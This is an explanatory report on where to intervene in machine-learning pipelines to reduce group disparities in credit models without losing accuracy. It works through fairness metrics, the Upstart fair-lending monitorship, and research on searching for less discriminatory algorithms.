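# Where to intervene in machine-learning development to make models fairer without losing accuracy

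## The steps of model development and how fairness and accuracy are measured

A predictive model is a program that estimates something unknown about a person or a case from information already on record. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate who needs extra care, and tax agencies to estimate whose return is wrong. Most developers now build them by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the model until its estimates fit the known outcomes of past cases.

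Machine-learning models often treat groups of people differently. For example, a credit model may approve a smaller share of Black applicants than of white applicants, or, among applicants who would have repaid, reject a larger share of the Black ones. Race and sex are examples of protected attributes, which are characteristics by which the law forbids treating people differently or by which a study compares their treatment. Whether making a model fairer also makes it less accurate, as many developers expect, depends partly on where they make the change. The long sequence of choices that produces a model is called its pipeline, and an intervention point is any step where a different choice can change how the model treats groups.

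### One loan model, from problem to decision

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) divides the machine-learning pipeline into seven steps. The first is a viability assessment. A bank that wants help deciding on personal loan applications, for example, would assess whether a model would do better than its current loan officers, and whether it has the data, staff and money to build and maintain one.

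The next step is problem formulation. The bank cares about creditworthiness, but no database records it directly, so the developer picks a target, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. The target might be a single missed payment, a default within two years, or the past decisions of the bank's own loan officers. A model that predicts missed payments ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind, even briefly, while one that predicts officers' decisions reproduces the officers' habits along with their judgement. The developer also decides at this step which information is acceptable as an input and which people the model will make predictions about.

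Next, the developer collects data, deciding which applicants, years and sources to include and how to link the sources. The bank has repayment histories only for people it lent to, so the records contain no outcome for anyone it refused. The developer then makes the records usable, which is called preprocessing. For example, if an application lacks an income figure, the developer can drop the application or fill in an estimate. The developer also constructs the model's input variables, called features, such as the ratio of debt to income. Choosing which features to keep is called feature selection.

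In statistical modelling, the developer chooses a type of model (such as a weighted sum, a collection of decision trees or a neural network) and a loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. The developer also sets hyperparameters, which are settings that the training procedure does not learn, such as how deep a tree may grow or how heavily to penalise complexity. Tuning means trying many combinations and keeping the best.

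The bank tests and validates the model by checking its estimates against records held back from training, so it has to decide what counts as a good result. Deployment and monitoring come last. The bank has to choose a cut-off to turn an estimate, such as an 83% chance of repayment, into a decision, and say whether a loan officer may overrule it. It also has to watch for changes in who applies.

### Why lenders look first at features and settings

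US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids it in any part of a credit transaction. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in the field. When a model shows too wide a gap between groups, many firms search for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning one that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap. US law can oblige a lender to adopt such an algorithm. Most participants described the same main method, "drop-one analysis", in which a firm removes one feature, retrains the model, checks the gap, then puts the feature back and removes another. A former regulator said that changing variables is usually "as far as companies go". A few firms do much more and build thousands of candidate models with different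 designs.

The custom comes from how many lenders read the law. They take the ban on using race in a lending decision to cover every step of building a model, which rules out training methods that use the protected attribute. Feature selection and tuning need the attribute only afterwards, to compare finished models. The review *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* therefore describes both as natural extensions of traditional practice, likely to raise less concern than methods that use protected status directly.

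Company structure also makes it hard to change models in subtle ways. At many of the firms in *The Fair Lending Model*, a separate compliance team runs the discrimination tests, and the people who build the model may not see the results. One engineer described modellers who were told that they had to change the model, but not how.

Dropping features one at a time and tuning hyperparameters both have some merit. Black, Naidu and colleagues cite two studies in which tuning made models fairer without reducing accuracy, and *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) documents model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals and groups. But one participant in the lending interviews called drop-one an "old school method" that no longer works. A likely reason is that a complex model can recover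 much of a deleted feature's information from the features that remain. Tuning is also limited, because searches mostly stay within one family of models and focus on hyperparameters, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) finds. Both methods leave the target, the records and the labels unchanged.

### Selection rates, true-positive rates and accuracy

Suppose the bank tests its model on 200 past applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and knows whether each one would repay.

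| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 66 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 54 | 25 |
| Approved but would default | 12 | 5 |
| Refused but would repay | 6 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome, which is 60% in A and 40% in B. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, counting both approvals of people who would repay and refusals of people who would not. Here, 162 of 200 decisions are correct, so accuracy is 81%.

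The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is 66% in A and 30% in B, so the selection-rate gap is 36 percentage points. American practitioners often use the ratio of the two rates instead, which here is 30/66, or 0.45, far below the four-fifths threshold that US employment regulators have traditionally used. The true-positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the model correctly identifies. It is 90% in A (54 of 60) and 62.5% in B (25 of 40), so the true-positive-rate gap is 27.5 percentage points.

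According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, regulators and courts have generally looked at differences in favourable outcomes, regardless of base rates, while academic work has concentrated on balancing error rates. A lender that chooses its model by error rates alone may therefore widen the gap that a regulator examines. A smaller gap also doesn't show whether one group did better or the other did worse. The bank could close the true-positive-rate gap by refusing good applicants in A until A's rate fell to 62.5%, the same as B's, without helping anyone in B. Checking each group's rate as well as the difference reveals this problem, which is called levelling down.

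These figures are also less certain than they appear. The true-positive rate in B is based on 40 people, and by the usual approximation the 27.5-point gap is compatible with a true gap of about 11 to 44 points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to audits that compare a single number with a fixed threshold, because in small groups they flag differences that are due to chance.

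When base rates differ, the measures can conflict. A perfect model would approve 60 people in A and 40 in B, which leaves no true-positive-rate gap but a selection-rate gap of 20 points. To approve 50 in each group, the bank would have to refuse ten people in A who would repay and accept ten in B who would not, which would lower accuracy from 100% to 90%. Equal error rates can also conflict with an approval meaning the same thing in both groups. In the table, 82% of approved applicants in A and 83% in B repay. If B had the same error rates as A, the bank would approve 90% of those in B who would repay and 30% of those who would not. That is 36 plus 18 people, of whom only 67% would repay. Ferrara credits Kleinberg and colleagues and, independently, Chouldechova with the general proof that error rates and the meaning of a score cannot both be equal across groups with different base rates,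 outside special cases such as a perfect model. The proof concerns exact equality, but *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) showed on five real datasets that many models come close on several measures at once if the user accepts a small margin between groups.

Researchers sort the methods for narrowing such gaps by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight than others. In-processing changes the training procedure. It either minimises the loss while keeping unfairness below a tolerance τ, or minimises the loss plus λ times the unfairness, where a larger λ makes the model fairer but worsens its fit (*Where to Intervene?*, 2026). Post-processing changes the trained model's outputs but not the model itself, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Changing the prediction target or collecting other data does not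 clearly fit any of these categories.

### What "little accuracy cost" can mean

The accuracy loss from a change is how much worse the changed model performs than the baseline, the model the user would otherwise have used, on whatever performance measure that user cares about. A claim that this loss is small can mean several things.

"Without losing accuracy" can mean no measurable loss. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a strict definition, under which the alternative model must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of these counts. A finding of no loss is more reliable when the test includes more people. An accuracy of 81% is uncertain by about five points either way when measured on 200 applicants, and by about half a point on 20,000. Comparing two models on the same people is usually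 more precise, but a small study can still miss a loss that a bank would notice within a year.

"Without losing accuracy" can also mean keeping the loss within a stated tolerance. The model that gives group B the same error rates as group A has an accuracy of 80%, one point below the baseline. It closes the true-positive-rate gap and cuts the selection-rate gap from 36 points to 12. A bank that tolerates a one-point loss in accuracy could adopt it.

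Real lenders differ as much as the two imaginary ones over how much performance they will give up. Some participants in *The Fair Lending Model* described searches that allow a performance loss of 1–2%. Others worked with modellers who would reject an alternative scoring 0.49 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from everyone else, because the baseline scored 0.50. One complained that the same firms let a model decay by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. The complaint is fair, because it is difficult for a firm that accepts such a loss through neglect to call it prohibitive when it comes with a smaller gap between groups. Many participants blamed these differences on the lack of any figure from the regulator.

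A change can improve one measure and worsen another. Suppose a revised model approves 41 people in B, of whom 31 would repay, and leaves A as it was. Accuracy rises slightly, to 81.5%, and both gaps shrink, but the bank now makes 22 bad loans instead of 17. If each default costs as much as three good loans earn, the bank's profit falls by about a third, from 28 units to 19. Accuracy treats refusing a good customer and accepting a defaulter as equal mistakes, which few lenders would do. Among the firms in the interviews, some used accuracy, some the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, some a forecast of dollars lost, and some the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter.

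### Where researchers have looked

Black, Naidu and colleagues have made the fullest count so far of fairness research by pipeline step. They gathered about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from eight conferences between 2018 and 2022, and kept about 300 that identified, measured or reduced unfairness arising at a particular step. Most of the 300 dealt with statistical modelling, chiefly with remedies. Few dealt with viability assessment, problem formulation, or deployment and monitoring. Only 17% of the papers offered a way to measure whether a given choice will lead to unfairness, which a developer would need in order to know where to start.

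A newer survey, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), searched one database up to September 2025 and classified 95 studies by development step, some under more than one. Six concerned problem definition, 25 data collection and preparation, 31 model development, 28 evaluation, and 34 monitoring and retraining. The last figure probably doesn't reflect a large change since 2022, because 30 of those 34 studies also appear in the survey's separate list of work on software testing, and only seven of the 95 appear under deployment. The search also required the word "software", so it would miss much of the work on medicine or tax. Both surveys found little research on problem definition, the first step, where someone decides what to predict.

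Working developers seem to prefer intervening in the data. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined 204 code repositories that use ready-made fairness tools, and 67% of them applied the tools to data. They did so mostly after labelling, when the decisions about whom to sample and how to label the data had already been made.

Black, Naidu and colleagues suspect that researchers neglect the early and late steps because these offer less room for new quantitative results. Their classroom exercise suggests that it is also hard to identify how a harm arises. The 37 students all had earlier training in machine learning and heard a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline with examples of harm from each step, but many could not trace a harm in a field of their choice back to its cause. One group blamed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black communities on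 its having only three racial categories, without explaining how that would cause the harm, and proposed selecting the training cases at random.

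## Upstart's lending model: a search limited to input features

Upstart is an American company that uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate, on behalf of the banks and investors that fund the loans. Since 2014 it has used information that most lenders ignore, including where an applicant went to college. Between 2020 and 2024 an outside monitor tested the model for discrimination, looked for a fairer version, and published much of what it found. The monitor changed only the input features and the tuning settings, so the case shows what a developer can achieve without changing the rest of the pipeline.

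### The agreement and the disparity

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study of lenders that use education data. It concluded that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for credit than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but after months of talks it signed an agreement in December 2020 with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. The published agreement (NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, 2020) required Upstart to hire the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor.

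Relman Colfax published four reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

Upstart changed its use of education data before the testing began. It started grouping colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' average admission-test scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group had the same average as all other colleges. These changes may have narrowed the gap between groups, but nobody knows by how much because Relman Colfax tested only the updated model.

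The model works in three stages. The first predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, which costs the lender interest. The second turns these predictions into an interest rate. In the third, Upstart refuses the applicant if the rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum. The banks' maximums therefore affect whether a disparity appears in approvals or in interest rates, because a bank with a low maximum refuses some applicants whom a bank with a higher one would approve at a high rate.

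Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know an applicant's race, so Upstart estimates it from surname and address. An applicant with an even chance of being Black or white counts as half a person in each group. By these estimates, Black applicants' approval rate in early 2021 was less than 0.90 times the rate for non-Hispanic white applicants. Relman Colfax found the same in data from later in 2021 and early 2022. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. The public reports omit the exact ratios as commercially sensitive, so readers can't tell how far below 0.90 the ratio for Black applicants fell. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

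The monitor chose 0.90 as its trigger instead of the more familiar four-fifths because a lender can retrain and retest an automated model fairly easily. The threshold also stops a trivial harm to one group from blocking a large gain for another. In Relman Colfax's example, a lender without a threshold might have to reject an alternative that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 because it lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

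### The legal test and the use of race

The search followed a doctrine in US discrimination law called disparate impact, which covers practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group. The test has three steps:

1. Does the model disproportionately disadvantage a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could an alternative serve that need with less disadvantage to the group?

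At the first step, Relman Colfax compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness. Adjusting for a credit score, for instance, would assume that no fairer score could serve the same purpose. A disparity at this step is not by itself a violation, and the firm found such disparities common in other lenders' models. At the second step, it assumed that predicting default and early repayment was a legitimate need. The remaining step was to search for an alternative.

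A separate doctrine, disparate treatment, limits how anyone can conduct that search. With narrow exceptions, a lender may not use race or a close proxy for race in a credit model, even with good intentions. A close proxy is a feature that helps predict repayment wholly or largely because it reveals race. Relman Colfax found no single feature in Upstart's model that appeared to act as a close proxy, but it could not check the combinations of features that the model forms internally.

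In its initial report, the firm warned that some methods from fairness research, such as using separate models for each race or improperly using race as a predictor, carry legal risks. Group-specific cut-offs raise the same concern. The firm therefore trained many candidate models without race and used race only afterwards, to compare their approval ratios. It looked for a model that was fairer and about as accurate.

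Upstart later took a less cautious view and told the monitor that it had deployed adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks for disparities during training and feeds them back to the first. That feedback normally requires some estimate of race during training, although the finished model doesn't use race as an input. Relman Colfax did not test the method, so its reports do not show whether the method worked better.

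### What the search found

Relman Colfax and its technical consultants built a copy of Upstart's model for predicting default and early repayment. They then used an optimisation procedure to pick subsets of the input features to try. For each subset, they tuned the model's settings, retrained it, and measured its error and disparities. They retrained promising candidates on Upstart's own system and ran the predictions through the pricing and approval stages.

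Most candidates either lost too much accuracy or did not improve the approval ratios. The third report focuses on two that did better, Model 2 and Model 4.

| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Black applicants' approval ratio | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

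Both models also raised the ratio for Hispanic applicants. The approval rate for Black applicants rose under both, so neither model achieved its gains by levelling down. Model 2, which the firm preferred, narrowed the gap for Black applicants but left their ratio below 0.90, as the firm's description of Model 4 implies.

Outsiders can't easily judge the accuracy loss, because Upstart measures error in points on a private scale. Without the baseline's score, they can't convert 4.8 points into a percentage. Relman Colfax found that Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the baseline did, which suggests that its extra error came mostly from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more defaulters than the baseline did, but a larger share of the people it flagged did default.

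The profit figures probably overstate the loss. The monitor calculated them by assuming that the baseline's predictions were exactly right, so any loan that an alternative offered at a lower rate than the baseline counted as underpriced. In a check on borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. By the same profit figures, Upstart would have gained from either alternative because it earns a fee for each accepted loan, while its banks and investors would have borne the expected loss.

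The approval ratios and profit figures are predictions for people who applied in early 2021, but the models learned only from people Upstart had already lent to. Choosing different features cannot supply the missing outcomes of the applicants Upstart refused.

### How much performance a fairer model may lose

Relman Colfax said it would probably have recommended Model 2, but not Model 4. Upstart rejected the rule behind that judgement.

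The monitor's rule is based on the fact that a model's measured error depends on which records are in the test set. Upstart divides its past loans at random into equal parts, called folds. It trains the model on all but one fold, measures the error on the remaining fold, and repeats this until it has tested on every fold. With five folds, the average error had a standard error of 10 points, meaning that new test data would give a result within 10 points of the reported average about 68% of the time. Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it deployed the baseline, so Relman Colfax argued that a court could well find that an alternative within the same 10-point range served the company's needs equally well. Model 2 was within that range, but Model 4 was outside it.

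Upstart compares two models by testing both on the same folds, taking the difference in error on each fold, and checking whether chance could explain the differences. Suppose the baseline's errors on five folds are 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 points, and an alternative does 5 points worse on every fold. The standard error of the baseline's average is about 7 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative, but Upstart would reject it because it did worse on every fold.

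Upstart is right that its method detects a real difference more reliably. Some folds are harder for every model, and comparing the two models fold by fold removes that shared variation. The monitor's range also shrinks as the lender uses more test results. The firm estimated that 15 folds would cut it from 10 points to about 5, although it considered that figure too narrow. How much loss a lender must tolerate would then depend partly on how it runs its tests, which has little to do with what the loss would cost.

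But Upstart's test shows only that a difference exists, not that it matters to the business. The company usually wants a gain of at least one point before it pays to update its model.

Relman Colfax tested whether such differences persist once a model is in use. It trained a simplified baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of five parts of the data. This supports the monitor's view that small differences can disappear when conditions change. The firm acknowledged, however, that it had chosen the alternative's features using data up to early 2021, so the alternative had indirectly benefited from the loans used to test it.

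Neither side persuaded the other. In a joint announcement, Upstart (2024) maintained that the monitor's approach would reduce its models' accuracy unacceptably. It also argued that banks can tolerate some loss of accuracy, but that its own business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to it. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might agree with Upstart, but warned that a lender that insists on equal performance will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, because developers optimise the baseline for the same measure they then use to judge the alternative.

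Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger for starting a search. It generally reserves adversarial debiasing for ratios below 0.80, citing the method's operating costs. The company said its stricter standard could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

### Two accounts of the same search

Researchers have drawn different lessons from the monitorship. Black, Naidu and colleagues stress that the fairer model performed worse and that the law may not have required Upstart to adopt it. They also stress that the monitor's work took so long that Upstart replaced its model before it was finished. They argue that searching blindly at one intervention point is almost certain to be expensive and to miss better models, and that tools for finding the source of a disparity anywhere in the pipeline might have led to an acceptable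 model sooner.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, treats the same search as a success. It reports that the monitor found "multiple viable" alternatives, and it uses the case to argue that the law should require companies to search for a less discriminatory algorithm before they deploy a model. Because of model multiplicity, it says, one that performs equally well almost always exists. Emily Black is the first author of both papers. The article discloses that two of its authors advised the Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship, and they drew only on the public reports.

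The accounts differ mainly over what counts as equal performance. Both alternatives had a larger average error than the baseline. Model 2 is "equally good" only with a tolerance of about 5 points, and Model 4 only with the 20-point range that Relman Colfax considered but decided not to use. The case is therefore good evidence that searching over features can find a fairer model with a small measured loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence that it can find one with no loss.

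Both papers also describe the search as exhaustive, and the second says that the monitor tried every possible subset of features. Relman Colfax, however, describes a large but selective search. Even 50 features have more than a quadrillion subsets, too many for anyone to train a model on each.

The search took almost two years from the agreement to the third report, for more than one reason. Relman Colfax attributes much of the labour to the safeguards that protected Upstart's confidential information, and says that a company testing its own model would work much faster. A search across the whole pipeline would have needed the same safeguards and access to more of the company's data, so it might not have been quicker. Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude only that Upstart could probably have found an alternative sooner and more cheaply if it had searched while building the model.

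### The law in late 2026

The monitor's third step relied partly on federal guidance that regulators have since begun to abandon. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a practice could be illegal if less harmful means could "reasonably" meet the same need as well. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, proposed to remove disparate impact from the regulation. Its annual fair-lending report the following month described a significant policy change, according to Orrick's *CFPB’s 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026). In 2024 the Bureau had made the use of automated systems in credit-card approvals one of its priorities. Opponents have sued over the Bureau's rollback. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act against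 many lenders that are not banks, retreated from disparate impact in August 2026. Some states are moving in the other direction, and California lawmakers have taken up their own bill.

The effect differs by type of loan. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency cannot overturn that ruling by changing a regulation, so mortgage lenders still have a federal legal reason to look for fairer models. Most of the personal loans that Upstart arranges fall outside that Act. A lender now takes less legal risk if it never looks for a fairer model, but using race to train one is still legally risky because the ban on disparate treatment remains in force.

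### Tuning and the choice of model type

The monitor retuned the settings as it changed the features, so the Upstart results do not show what tuning achieves on its own. Two older studies examined tuning separately. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2021) presents an automated search for settings. The method trains a few models, uses the results to estimate how the settings affect accuracy and unfairness, picks the next combination that looks both accurate and fair enough, and repeats. With random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, tuning alone produced models that were competitive with methods designed specifically for fairness. Settings that restrict a model's complexity tended to go with smaller gaps. This may be partly because a heavily restricted model distinguishes less between people in general. Giving everyone the same score, for example,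 would eliminate the gap but make the model useless.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022), searched the settings of five standard algorithms across six applications. They found some combinations that reduced unfairness without reducing accuracy, and others that increased unfairness. For example, limiting the number of features that a random forest considers could amplify bias. A developer who tunes for accuracy alone may therefore make a model less fair without noticing.

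Both studies tuned one type of model at a time, and Relman Colfax also kept the type Upstart already used. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, by researchers at the National Fair Housing Alliance and Durham University, recommends comparing different types first. It repeats an analysis by Lee and Floridi, using US mortgage records from 2021 instead of 2011. The researchers train several types of model, with and without race as a feature, and plot how far each one widens access to credit against how much it harms minority applicants. A lender can then see what it would give up by choosing one type over another, with much less work than tuning thousands of versions of each.

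However, mortgage records like these are a limited test of accuracy because they show whether a lender approved an application but not whether the borrower repaid. A model can therefore score well on them by copying lenders' past decisions. The same researchers report in a footnote that a larger intervention, changing the training procedure of mortgage models, reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

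## Training the same model many times on credit, housing and criminal-risk data

The monitor of Upstart's model varied the input features and the settings. A developer can also get different models without changing any design choice, because most training procedures involve chance. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, may determine which records the procedure trains on, their order, and the model's starting values. Retraining with a new seed is the simplest source of model multiplicity. Researchers have measured how much fairer a model can get when a developer trains many versions this way and keeps the one with the smallest fairness gap.

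### Equal accuracy with a smaller gap

Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example retrains its model and tests the new one on the same 200 applicants.

| | A, first model | A, second model | B, first model | B, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 66 | 58 | 30 | 40 |
| Approved and would repay | 54 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| Approved but would default | 12 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Refused but would repay | 6 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
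| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 | 80 | 80 |

Both models are 81% accurate overall and equally accurate within each group. But the selection-rate gap falls from 36 points to 18, and the true-positive-rate gap from 27.5 points to about 8. Group A loses eight approvals, four of them for people who would have repaid. The bank makes 80 good loans instead of 79 and 18 bad ones instead of 17. If a default again costs as much as three good loans earn, the bank's profit falls from 28 units to 26.

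The gaps can shrink at equal accuracy because accuracy counts mistakes without regard to their direction. Approving someone who will default raises the group's selection rate, and refusing someone who would repay lowers it:

selection rate = base rate + share wrongly approved − share wrongly refused

In group B, the first model gives 40 + 5 − 15 = 30 and the second gives 40 + 10 − 10 = 40. Both make 20 mistakes, so a training procedure that rewards only accuracy does not favor either.

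The equation also limits how far the gap can move, and the limit is tighter for more accurate models. The two shares of mistakes add up to the group's error rate, so a group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by at most its error rate. With 18% errors in A and 20% in B, the selection rate can lie between 42% and 78% in A and between 20% and 60% in B. These ranges overlap, so a model this accurate could have no gap. With 5% errors in each group, the ranges would be 55–65% and 35–45%, and the gap could not fall below 10 points. In general, the gap can reach zero only if the two error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates.

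The bound shows only what is arithmetically possible. A bank cannot choose which applicants its model will misjudge without first knowing who will repay.

### Four limits on the search

*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines what a court could reasonably expect of a company that must look for a fairer model. It describes four limits on that search (statistical, mathematical, computational and consumer-welfare) and explains how to ease each one. The revised version, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), develops the statistical argument further and drops the welfare limit from the main text.

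Suppose a rejected applicant sues a lender and proposes an alternative model. The court cannot measure accuracy on everyone who applied after the lender's model launched, because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. It might instead measure accuracy on the lender's development data and the selection-rate gap on the later applicants. Laufer and colleagues show that almost every lender would fail this test. If no two applicants have identical records, a rule could approve exactly those people in the development data who repaid, and all the later applicants. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the development data and have no selection-rate gap on the later applicants, but it would be useless for the next applicant. No plaintiff would propose such a crude rule, but no clear line separates it from a flexible model fitted to both datasets.

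Less extreme searches in hindsight also exaggerate how much the gap could have been reduced, because a measured gap depends partly on who happens to be in the data. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 36 points, and tests each on a different sample of 200 applicants. Chance alone would typically move each measured gap by 6 or 7 points, and the smallest of the 100 would be about 20 points on average. That model would look nearly as good as the second model in the table, but on new applicants its gap would return to 36. Testing all the models on the same people reduces this error, because chance shifts their measured gaps in similar ways, but doesn't remove it. Developers normally guard against it by testing the chosen model on held-out data that played no part in the choice, but a plaintiff who has searched all the available data has none left for that test.

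Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that a court should ask how the alternative would probably perform on new people. The court should be able to reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the baseline, with a significantly smaller gap. Measured results are usually a fair guide when both models are of the same type. If the plaintiff offers a complex neural network as the alternative to a simple model, the court has to judge whether the network's advantage would hold on new people. Laufer and colleagues would use only the data the lender had during development to decide whether it did wrong, although later data would help in choosing a model for the future. They do not say how a court should reconcile these two purposes.

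**Mathematical.** Here Laufer and colleagues assume that the company knows exactly who would repay and may decide some cases at random. They define the model's usefulness to the company, U, as the true-positive rate minus λ times the false-positive rate, which is the share of defaulters it approves. The weight λ says how much wrong approvals matter. A model with no selection-rate gap can match the baseline's usefulness if and only if the baseline's U is no higher than

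U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates (BR₁ and BR₂), and n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of people who would repay and default. In the loan example all four counts are 100, so with λ = 1 the threshold is 0.8. That corresponds to 90% accuracy, the same figure the error-rate bound gives. The bank's first model has a U of 0.79 − 0.17 = 0.62, far below the threshold.

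A company therefore can't usually argue that high accuracy forces it to keep its gap, because few real models are accurate enough for the limit to apply. Laufer and colleagues caution that it may still not be possible to train the alternative. The formula also shows that levelling down may be the cheapest way to close a gap. If λ is 3, a bank with a perfect model would close the gap by refusing 20 good applicants in A, since approving defaulters in B would cost it more.

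**Computational.** The company now knows, by assumption, how common each combination of features is in each group and how likely people with that combination are to repay, and it must choose which combinations to approve. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding out whether a fairer choice exists is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Their proof starts from a puzzle known to be hard, which is to pick numbers from a list of positive and negative integers so that they add up to zero. They turn each integer into a type of applicant, with positive integers in one group and negative in the other, so that finding a fairer lending rule would also solve the puzzle.

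However, the difficulty is in finding the exact optimum. A company can find a rule close to the fairest one reasonably quickly, in time that grows with the cube of the problem's size. Such a rule is enough if a court ignores trivial improvements. Laufer and colleagues also ran exact and approximate methods on 250 small simulated problems, and the approximate ones were usually right. The guarantee still depends on full knowledge of the population, which no lender has.

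**Consumer welfare.** An alternative model can satisfy the lender and narrow the gap in approval rates while leaving borrowers worse off. In an invented population like the one in Laufer and colleagues' proof, groups A and B each have 100 people. The baseline model approves 20 strong applicants in each group, plus 80 middling ones in A and 10 in B. Half of these middling applicants will repay. An alternative that refuses all of them cuts the gap from 70 percentage points to zero. The lender gains if a default costs it more than a repaid loan earns. But if borrowers benefit more from a loan they repay than they suffer from a default, borrowers in both groups are worse off overall.

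The remedy is to require that the alternative also serve borrowers at least as well as the existing model. Nobody knows exactly how borrowers weigh a loan against a default (λ), but a model's usefulness to them is linear in λ, so an alternative that is better at both ends of a plausible range is better throughout it. Checking this adds little work to a search, and without the requirement a court could order a lender to adopt a model that helps nobody in the disadvantaged group.

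### Checking all linear models at once

Retraining a model many times samples only some of the possible models, so failing to find a fairer one is weak evidence that none exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can also show that no fairer linear model exists. A linear model approves an applicant if a weighted sum of the features reaches a cut-off.

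The search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each applicant has a variable that is 1 if the model makes a mistake about them and 0 if it doesn't. The solver looks for weights that minimise the gap, provided the model refuses no larger a share of good applicants, and approves no larger a share of defaulters, than the baseline does. It divides the possible weights into regions and discards a region once it proves that nothing in it beats the best model so far.

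It returns that best model and a lower bound on the gap of any permitted linear model. If the returned model's gap equals the bound, no permitted linear model is fairer on those data. If no model meets the conditions, or if the bound is close to the baseline's gap, the auditor has shown that no worthwhile linear alternative exists on those data.

The conditions are stricter than equal accuracy. The second loan model would fail them because it approves 18 of 100 defaulters, one more than the first. It would pass under the definition in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, which requires equal or better accuracy in each group.

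Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on data about home-equity loans, German credit applicants and American incomes. Each audit compared two groups, either men and women or people with short and long credit records, and minimised the gap in true-positive rates between them. In all 18, they found a model with a smaller gap on the audit data, and in 14 they proved that it was the best linear one. The gap was still smaller on fresh test data in 15 of the audits. In one home-equity audit, it fell from 13.9 points to 3.3 on the audit data and from 10.2 to 2.3 on the test data.

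The limits on wrong approvals held up less well. In 15 of the 18 audits, the published test results show that the alternative approved a larger share of the people it should have refused than the baseline did. In one German audit, this share was 34% for the baseline and 62% for the alternative, though the German dataset has only 1,000 people, about 200 of them in the audit set. The hindsight problem therefore affects the business conditions as well as the fairness gain. Gillis and colleagues sensibly advise lenders to treat a discovered model as a reason to revisit their own, not as a replacement ready for use.

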